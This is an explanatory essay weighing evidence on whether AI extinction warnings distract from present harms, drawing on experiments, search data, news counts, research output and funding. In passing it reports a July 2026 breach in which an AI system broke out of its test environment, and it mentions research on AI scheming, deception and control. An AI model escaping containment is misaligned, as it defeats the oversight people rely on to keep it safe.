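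The industry-strategy argument can also be made against a focus on present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved people's full attention and doubted the more speculative predictions. Meta had an interest in saying so, since strict rules for the most capable models would have applied to its own. A company can evidently find either message convenient, depending on which rules it expects to face, so a message's convenience is poor evidence that it is false.

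The two complaints do differ in how much they depend on forecasts. A man arrested by police because of a faulty face match loses weeks in jail whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. But the harm from delaying action on catastrophe depends heavily on when dangerous systems arrive. If they are three years away and the means to inspect them take six years to develop, every lost year matters a great deal. If they are 40 years away, governments could spend a few years on present harms first and still be ready, especially if the regulators they trained in the meantime could do both jobs.

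When either catastrophic risks or present harms lose attention, the other may not gain it. At France's 2025 AI summit, people worried about extinction lost attention mainly to commerce, not to campaigners against discrimination.

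## Experiments on how risk messages change public concern

The version of the distraction claim about public concern is the easiest of the five to test by experiment. Researchers can randomly assign some people to read warnings of extinction and others to read nothing, then ask everyone how they rate the dangers of bias or lost jobs. Random assignment should make the two groups much alike at the start, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the warnings.

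### Three studies with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best-known test in 2024, recruiting participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

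Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate risks, and one about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three topics would be presented in equally sensational language.

In Study 1, participants rated AI's *capability* by answering how likely it was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that these answers mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the harm would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3, they asked about all three.

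The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
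| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. That threshold is too lenient when researchers run many tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

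An adjusted P allows for the number of tests. The crudest adjustment multiplies each P by that number, up to a maximum of 1. Hoes and Gilardi used a milder one, which turned one P of 0.04 into 0.25, but it still leaves only one significant change in the table. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harms, whereas distraction would have made them think it less capable. The rise was smaller in Study 3, however, and it depends on the question that Hoes and Gilardi distrusted.

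The fall of 0.42 in rated impact in Study 2 counts against the claim in the paper's title that existential risk narratives "do not distract". It fits the critics' claim that talk of extinction makes present harms look small. The adjusted P of 0.051 just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that cut-off is only a convention. Hoes and Gilardi report the fall openly, and they ran Study 3 partly to check whether the earlier findings would hold up. There, rated impact rose slightly, by 0.11, so the fall was not replicated.

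A non-significant result does not prove that the headlines had no effect, so it helps to work out how large an effect Study 3 could have missed. A P of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero. (The standard error is roughly how far an estimate would vary from one sample to the next.) This gives:

standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95 per cent interval ≈ 0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146) ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

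Study 3's results are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42, but they are consistent with a fall of up to 0.18, which is 2 per cent of the scale's range. A fall of that size in every reader would hardly matter, but the same average could also mean that one reader in ten dropped by nearly two points.

The results of Studies 2 and 3 differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks. Study 3's participants were all American, and each rated all of these statements. Either difference could explain part of the gap, but with so many results to compare, it may also be a fluke.

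The capability ratings provide a more direct test of crowding out. On the ten-point scale in Study 3, the existential headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.31. The same calculation as above gives an interval of −0.11 to 0.39 for the change in the rating for immediate risks. If the 0.31 gain is accurate, the rating for immediate risks fell by at most about a third as much, and may not have fallen at all. This is inconsistent with a strict version of the distraction hypothesis, in which any increase in concern about extinction causes an equal decrease in concern about present harms.

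Hoes describes the finding more carefully than the title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### What five headlines leave untested

The control group read nothing, so the experiment measures the effect of adding extinction stories to what people already read. Critics are often worried that extinction stories replace stories about present harms, and a comparison with people who read neither kind does not measure the effect of that loss.

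Participants also read their five headlines just once. By the time of the studies, everyone, including the control group, had lived through a year of news about extinction. If that coverage had changed how people thought about present harms, it would have done so in every group, so the experiment could not have detected the change.

The ratings also did not force participants to choose between dangers, since a person could give every one nine out of ten. Studies 1 and 2 did include rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Even a ranking requires no sacrifice, unlike a decision about a grant or a bill.

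The participants were paid volunteers, not ministers, editors or grant committees. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### The finite pool of worry

Climate psychologists have for decades studied a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when one threat alarms them more, they worry less about others. Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Findings after the 2008 financial crisis seemed to support it, as both Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh found signs that the recession had made people think less about climate change. *Cross-crisis effects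 of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, "affect generalisation", which predicts that worry about one danger spreads to others.

The pandemic was a hard test of both, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, compared 1,858 British residents' answers from April 2019 with their answers from June 2020, during lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Ratings of how serious it was for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19.

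But people in Britain tweeted about the climate much less during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. Tweets containing the word "covid" made up only 1.5 per cent of the total, far too few to halve the climate share just by adding to the number of tweets. Part of the drop may be because 2019 was an unusually busy year for climate protest.

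Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of *attention*, and they report only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Earlier work by Weber, a co-author of this paper, and Whitmarsh, a co-author of the British study, had supported the hypothesis that these findings weaken. In an early poster on the research, Sisco (2020) went further and concluded that "worry begets worry".

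*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed, citing some that worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and that it falls during armed conflicts. The British result also may not apply to AI. Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry by 2020. Concern about biased software is newer and probably less settled, so another fear might displace it more easily. However, extinction and discrimination by AI involve the same technology, which may help worry about one spread to the other. Sisco's poster reports that the perceived similarity of COVID-19 and climate change played some part in his results.

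The distinction between worry and attention matters for the experiments on AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, which the pandemic studies mostly found can expand to cover a new threat. Those studies found attention to be limited, but Hoes and Gilardi's survey directed participants' attention to each danger by asking them to rate it, so nobody had to remember discrimination unprompted or find time to read about it.

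### Longer warnings and a live audience

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it, and found that it made little difference. Between January and May 2026, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms. Participants answered questions before and after reading.

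Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably was overwhelming, with a factor of about 147,000. They also lost confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change; the data fitted "no change" seven times better than "change". The result on loss of control was inconclusive, although one would expect such a packet to affect views on that most.

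Two of the findings offer limited evidence on the distraction hypothesis. First, reading about doom did not change people's expectations about work, as one would expect if present concerns are robust. But most of the questions on work were about whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, not whether participants worried about losing a job. Second, there was modest evidence against the claim that talk of doom lets AI's makers escape blame. Fewer than 100 participants ranked who was responsible for a harm before and after reading, and the data favoured no change in their rankings by a factor of about five for users and three for developers. However, the study only compared answers before and after reading, and it used different questions on responsibility each time, so the order of the questions could have affected the answers.

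A live event can move some people much further. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered it.

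People who attend a talk with that title are not typical, there was no control group, and Soares is one of the book's two authors. The survey covered existential risk and whether it should be a global priority, so it cannot show whether anyone became less concerned about other issues. The results do suggest that newcomers are worth studying separately, because their views are the least settled and an average over the whole audience could hide a large change among them.

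### Which messages persuade people to act

Campaigners also want to know which warnings would get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, together with the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and the agency Blue State. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions that displayed four of the messages at random, picking the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. Repeated choices like these let pollsters estimate how strong each message is relative to the others.

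Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", which is a slight exaggeration, because people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality and mental health, which are harms people already suffer. Present harms therefore did not always beat catastrophic ones. Wording also mattered. One message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme. Each theme had only three messages, so a single clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's result in the same way.

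This kind of test measures how persuasive messages are, not whether concern about one risk crowds out concern about another. Everyone saw a mixture of themes, so no group read only about extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not check whether anybody's concern about jobs fell. The scores are also relative, so the extinction messages could have persuaded most readers and still come last if the others persuaded more. If anything, the low score counts a little against the distraction hypothesis, since a message that few people find compelling is unlikely to crowd out their other concerns. The score better supports a different complaint, that campaigners who lead with extinction waste attention they could have used to win support.

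Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer because they want to mobilise the public and hope that rules adopted because of present harms, such as independent audits and tests before release, will later help prevent catastrophes. They present the message test as support for that strategy. They admit that such a campaign might lead only to age limits for chatbots. They also acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations, one of which is that people avoid reminders of death.

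Extinction was also a weak message in a British trial, but jobs did not come first, as they had in the American test. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Jobs may have come first in the American test partly because it had no environmental theme.

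All these experiments predate the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, when people could still regard an AI system breaking out of its test environment as science fiction. Soon after the breach, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the breach, and ends with possible future catastrophes. In that sequence, the current and catastrophic harms support each other. Focus groups are small, though, and these did not randomly assign people to hear the story with or without its ending, so it is unclear whether mentioning catastrophes adds to the story's effect.

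### Officials and fixed budgets

The distraction that critics fear most would happen in legislatures and foundations, where experiments and even surveys are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on the subject.

The closest thing to a test on officials is a field experiment by Schiff and Schiff (2023), reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control version only described the organisation. They measured engagement by counting who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information raised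 it by 28 per cent. Emails about AI's ethical implications drew as much engagement as emails about economic and technological competition.

That last result is mildly reassuring for people who work on present harms, because legislators engaged with ethics about as much as with competition, a subject politicians care about a great deal. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that legislators in states with no AI laws yet were significantly more likely to engage, so early messages may have the most influence. But the emails didn't test warnings about extinction, and clicking a link takes only a few seconds. A better test of distraction would be to send half the offices a warning about extinction, wait a few weeks, and then invite all of them to a webinar on discrimination by AI. Lower attendance from the warned offices would be evidence that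 extinction warnings crowd out legislators' attention to present harms.

No published experiment appears to make people divide a budget between present harms and existential risk after reading about one of them. Such an experiment may be worth running, because concern probably affects views on spending. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study, found that people who felt more threatened by coronavirus or climate change were also more willing to see public money spent on research into that threat. Some people also already see AI risk as competing for resources. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36 per cent of those who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction said other priorities were more important.

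The list of causes offered to participants would limit what such an experiment could show. Suppose people who have read nothing give £10 out of £100 to preventing extinction by AI, £20 to stopping discrimination by AI and £70 to hospitals. Another group reads about extinction first and gives £16 to preventing it. If this group gives £17 to stopping discrimination, half of the extra £6 has come from present harms. If it still gives £20, all of the extra money has come from hospitals. If the list included only the two AI causes, every extra pound for one would have to come from the other, so the experiment would find crowding out regardless of what participants thought.

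## Data on search, news, research and funding

Warnings about extinction from AI have been common since the spring of 2023, and people on both sides of the debate cite trends since then in internet searches, news coverage, conferences and grants. These data cover years of real behaviour, which a survey experiment can't. But the warnings were not randomly assigned, so something else may have caused any change that followed them.

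### Google searches in 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, was one of the first to look for evidence. In late 2023 he complained that both critics and defenders were making confident claims about distraction without checking any data. He says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

Grunewald's main data were Google searches from January 2022 onwards. If talk of extinction had crowded out interest in present harms, searches for those harms and for the people who study them should have fallen. He followed 14 topics, including "algorithmic bias", the critics Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, and the AI Now Institute. He compared searches after the surge of spring 2023 with those between the launch of ChatGPT and the surge. Searches rose for 11 of the 14 topics. "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation, a measure of how much searches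 for a topic usually vary, while "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by 0.5.

Interest in everything to do with AI was growing at the time, so Grunewald also fitted a simple causal model. Written as an equation, it is roughly:

y = βx + γg + u

Here y is searches for one of the 14 topics, x is searches for existential risk from AI, g is searches for AI in general and u is everything else. The coefficient β is the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the topic when general interest in AI stays the same. The model allows general interest to affect both x and y, but it assumes that x and y have no other common cause and that y does not affect x.

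| Search topic | Estimated effect (standard deviations) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |

Only four of the 14 intervals exclude zero, two above it and two below. The effects are also fairly small, since a rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from an average week to about the 62nd percentile. The result for "AI ethics" fits the distraction hypothesis best. "Copyright" is less informative, as Grunewald notes, because many people who search for it have no interest in AI. The positive results for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, may come from the dispute over extinction risk. Reporters writing about extinction wanted an opposing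 view, and readers may then have looked up the critics they quoted. Those searches may not lead to more attention to present harms such as wrongful arrests.

General interest in AI could produce a false link or hide a real one. If Grunewald had left it out of the model, his estimate would have been β + γr, where r is the correlation between searches for existential risk and searches for AI in general. If r were 0.6 and γ were 0.5, the estimate would be +0.3 even if talk of extinction had no effect (β = 0). That is as large as the estimate for the Algorithmic Justice League. If the talk reduced interest in a topic (β = −0.2), the estimate would be +0.1, which would look like a slight increase in interest instead of crowding out.

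Including general interest removes this error only if searches for AI measure that interest well. Many of those searches probably came from people who wanted to try a chatbot, so they are a rough measure of interest in AI as a public issue. There could also be other shared causes, such as a scandal at an AI company.

Grunewald checked the model by asking whether it linked interest in existential risk to the people who warn about it. It mostly did, with estimates of 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell and 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky. He found this reassuring, but the low estimate for Yudkowsky is a little worrying. Yudkowsky wrote one of that spring's best-known articles, which called for shutting down AI development, so a surge of interest in extinction should have sent more people to him than to Bender. With estimates of 0.1 for him and 0.4 for her, the model could easily miss a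 modest amount of crowding out.

Grunewald also found that several critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge. But following someone takes little effort, and people can follow both Yudkowsky and Bender. Grunewald admits that each kind of evidence is weak alone and concludes only that together they give some reason to doubt the distraction claim "so far". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics whose followers he counted, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. Narayanan thinks neither individual opinions nor the coalitions that lobby for AI policy have supported it.

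### How much news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the broadest count of news coverage. The researchers collected English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported negative impacts of AI and to sort the impacts by type. One article could count in several categories.

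| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, but it did not dominate the coverage in this sample. Discrimination appeared in 13.0 per cent of all articles and privacy in 13.6 per cent, each nearly twice the share for existential risk, even though the period includes the whole surge of 2023. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent).

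Allaham and his co-authors could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, mostly because of paywalls, so some of the newspapers that ministers read are probably missing. GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only moderately well, and the study leaves out the categories on which the model did worst. The shares combine nearly three years of coverage, so they can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer in May 2023. They also give a sentence at the end of an article the same weight as a front-page headline.

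That last problem may explain why people disagree about how the press has covered AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that they wrote more about everyday uses and current impacts than about speculative futures. But the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work appears in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, has documented articles that put extinction first. They can both be right, because extinction can take up a small share of the coverage but many of the most alarming headlines.

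The categories can mislead too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries, used a different list with no separate category for existential risk. Stories about extinction fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and 20 per cent of the American articles mentioned risks in that category. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the end of humanity.

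The "discrimination and toxicity" category is just as mixed. It appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets complained, for instance, that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and a faulty face match that led police to wrongly arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. A critic who wants more coverage of discrimination by AI probably means the second kind, but the count combines both.

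All these figures are out of date for the autumn of 2026. NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026), broadcast in mid-September, said fears of extinction had surged in the previous week, after current and former Anthropic researchers gave public warnings. By the end of the month, a columnist wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that "scarcely a single news website or cable show" had not covered the subject. He thought the subject was distracting people from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres.

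He may be right about the volume of coverage, but he gives an impression, not a count. The media-monitoring company CARMA analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets for *Perceptions of AI* (2026), but the data stop in June, before the Hugging Face breach and the warnings of September. CARMA looked more closely at military AI, a backlash among young people and the influence of chief executives, but these subjects don't correspond to a division between present and existential risks.

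The September surge would be a good test, because it was sudden and researchers can date it to within a few days. They could count daily stories about biased software, deepfakes and job losses in the same outlets from July to November. A drop just after the first warnings, in the outlets that gave them the most space, would be fairly good evidence of crowding out.

### Whether the same people worry about both

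Many Americans were unhappy about AI before the latest warnings about extinction. A Quinnipiac poll that Senator Bernie Sanders cited in April 2026 found that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 55 per cent thought it would do more harm than good. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people had turned against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Years of extinction warnings therefore did not prevent widespread concern about present harms, though they may have limited it.

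Finding out whether people who fear a catastrophe worry less about present harms requires each person's answers to both questions, which pollsters' headline figures don't include. If a poll finds that 40 per cent of people fear extinction and 70 per cent expect job losses, the share who hold both views could be anything from 10 per cent (40 + 70 − 100) to 40 per cent. That means anywhere from a quarter to all of the people who fear extinction could also expect job losses. Both worries can also become more common from one year to the next while the two groups overlap less.

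Even a table of joint answers would not establish the cause. A positive correlation seems likely, because people who distrust technology companies tend to expect every kind of harm from them. But this distrust could hide a distraction effect, as this invented poll of 200 people shows.

| Group | Fear extinction | Of these, worried about bias | Do not fear extinction | Of these, worried about bias |
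|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who distrust technology | 60 | 42 (70%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| 100 who trust technology | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| All 200 | 70 | 44 (63%) | 130 | 59 (45%) |

In each group, people who fear extinction are ten points less likely to worry about bias, but in the whole sample they are 18 points more likely to, because most of them come from the distrustful group, where worry about bias is common. A pollster who published only the bottom row would seem to have refuted the distraction hypothesis, even though the data fit it. The opposite mistake is also possible. If younger people worried more about bias and less about extinction for reasons unrelated to distraction, the two worries would still seem to compete.

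Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by assigning the headlines at random. Among ordinary polls, the most useful would interview the same people before and after a surge of warnings, since their general attitude to technology would change little in a few weeks. Pollsters who interviewed a panel in August 2026 could still learn a lot by interviewing it again.

Politicians have an interest in appealing both to people who worry about catastrophe and to people who worry about present harms. Sanders evidently does not expect voters to choose between the two. He has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but the headline on his April article in the Wall Street Journal listed jobs, equality, human connection and democracy as AI's victims, "and maybe the human race".

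### What AI researchers publish

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It counts a paper as safety research if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and as ethics research if it is about harms that AI does to people and groups.

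| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, and a critic could reasonably say that safety now leads the discussion. But ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same years, and their share rose too. The conferences almost tripled in size, so safety papers did not have to displace other papers.

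The one sign that safety research may be displacing ethics research comes from the seven conferences that are not mainly about ethics. Their ethics share fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025, while safety reached 6.4 per cent. Silva's totals imply that the ethics share at these conferences averaged about 4.1 per cent over the six years, so it had fallen from a recent high to its usual level. A fall of one percentage point in 2025 would be about 200 papers, and they accepted 1,255 safety papers that year. Even if the growth in safety caused the whole fall, most of that growth cannot have come at the expense of ethics papers.

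Silva finds that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, concern catastrophic risk. These papers fall into four subfields: scheming and deception by AI systems (14 papers), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), control of systems that may be working against their users (2) and biological risk (1). Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

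The figure of 28 is probably too low as a count of papers motivated by fear of a catastrophe. Many people study interpretability in the hope of detecting a deceptive system one day, and another 113 papers are about how humans could supervise AI more capable than themselves. Silva also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears. Still, these conferences include so few studies of extinction scenarios that it is hard to argue they have pushed out fairness research. People who call extinction a global priority also have to explain why so little of the peer-reviewed work deals with it directly.

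Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented discussion with many bold claims and little to support them, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026).

Other results in Silva's count support the critics. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva acknowledges that part of this follows from the definitions, because a paper on social bias in a language model normally counts as ethics. Silva therefore also checked which words authors used for racial harm, regardless of how the paper was classified. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm as a safety problem.

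This matters because safety measures can harm some people. Several of the 254 papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave better, worked badly for speakers of African American English. They presented the problem as one of ethics and often appeared where few safety researchers would see them. A safety team that never reads such work may keep building filters that cause this harm.

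The field can fairly be criticised for this neglect, but the numbers don't show that safety research caused work on race to shrink. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 and stayed at 5 to 7 per cent of ethics research throughout. The counts are approximate because the models read only titles and abstracts, and they missed papers that referred to Black people indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients".

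Some present harms get little attention from either field. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks in developers' model documentation and in academic frameworks with 869 real incidents. Malicious use, such as fraud, and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations and bias. Academic frameworks focused on governance, social effects and loss of human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15 per cent of the incidents. The incident database relies on news reports, so it over-represents whatever journalists notice. If too few researchers study scams, talk of extinction is only one possible reason. Another, suggested by Rao and colleagues, is that harms which depend on how people misuse a system are hard to foresee.

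### Whether safety and ethics researchers work together

Critics also worry about where talent goes, which co-authorship data can partly show. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences. They classified authors as safety or ethics researchers by the vocabulary of their papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random.

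Roytburg and Miller call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between them. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. A few prolific people connect most research networks, and the division between safety and ethics adds only a little to this concentration. The fields are also less separate than the headline finding suggests, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers in the data had used the vocabulary of both.

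Even a deep division between fairness and safety research would be ambiguous evidence about distraction, because the two fields can compete for the same computer science graduates even if their researchers never write papers together. Career records would be better evidence, since they could show how many people moved from fairness to safety after 2023.

### Who pays for each kind of work

Complaints about funding usually start with a few very rich donors. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes the growth of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI to three of them, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Organisations that work on present harms rely more on older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Grunewald looked up some of those foundations' grants in 2023. Three recipients had new funding that can be compared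 with an earlier grant from the same donor.

| Donor and recipient | 2021 grant | Per year | 2023 grant | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $0.11m | $1.33m over 3 years | $0.44m |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00m over 3 years | $0.33m | $1.10m over 2 years | $0.55m |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.10m | $0.35m over 2 years | $0.18m |

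These organisations did not lose their funding when extinction became a popular subject. The two Ford grants came in August 2023, after the surge, although the MacArthur grant may have come before it. But three recipients are too few to represent the field, and the table leaves out a $1 million MacArthur grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, for which Grunewald lists no follow-up grant. The grants he lists total about $3.1 million in 2021 and $3.3 million in 2023, an increase smaller than inflation. Foundations also take months to decide, so grants made in 2023 could hardly reflect a change of priorities that began that spring.

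In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without saying over how many years. In October 2025, ten foundations, several of them the same, launched Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. On the catastrophic-risk side, Moskovitz's main funding body, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million in 2025 for technical research on AI safety. These amounts aren't comparable, because Humanity AI is a five-year promise for broad purposes and the $40 million was a single funding round by one donor. Nobody seems to have published totals that count both kinds of work by the same rules, so claims that one side has several times as much money as the other deserve some suspicion.

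Even a reliable ratio would show only how much attention or money each concern receives, not whether one takes it from the other. In a related dispute, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) argue in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* that philosophers give too much attention to the possible rights of future robots and too little to people whom biased software harms today, but they say their criteria "do not assume zero-sum displacement". A critic of AI safety funding can similarly argue that it may be wrong to spend more on preventing extinction than on preventing discrimination, even if every dollar for extinction is new money.

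Funding for catastrophic risk crowds out work on present harms only if its donors would otherwise have paid for that work. Moskovitz's foundation also funds malaria prevention, farm-animal welfare and pandemic preparation, so the extra money it spent on AI safety may have been more likely to come from those causes. Bankman-Fried's money disappeared when his company collapsed in November 2022, before the surge of warnings began. Ford and MacArthur could have diverted money from present harms, but Grunewald's list gives no clear sign that they did. Ford's grants rose from about $1.9 million in 2021 to $2.4 million in 2023, while MacArthur's fell from $1.2 million to $0.85 million.

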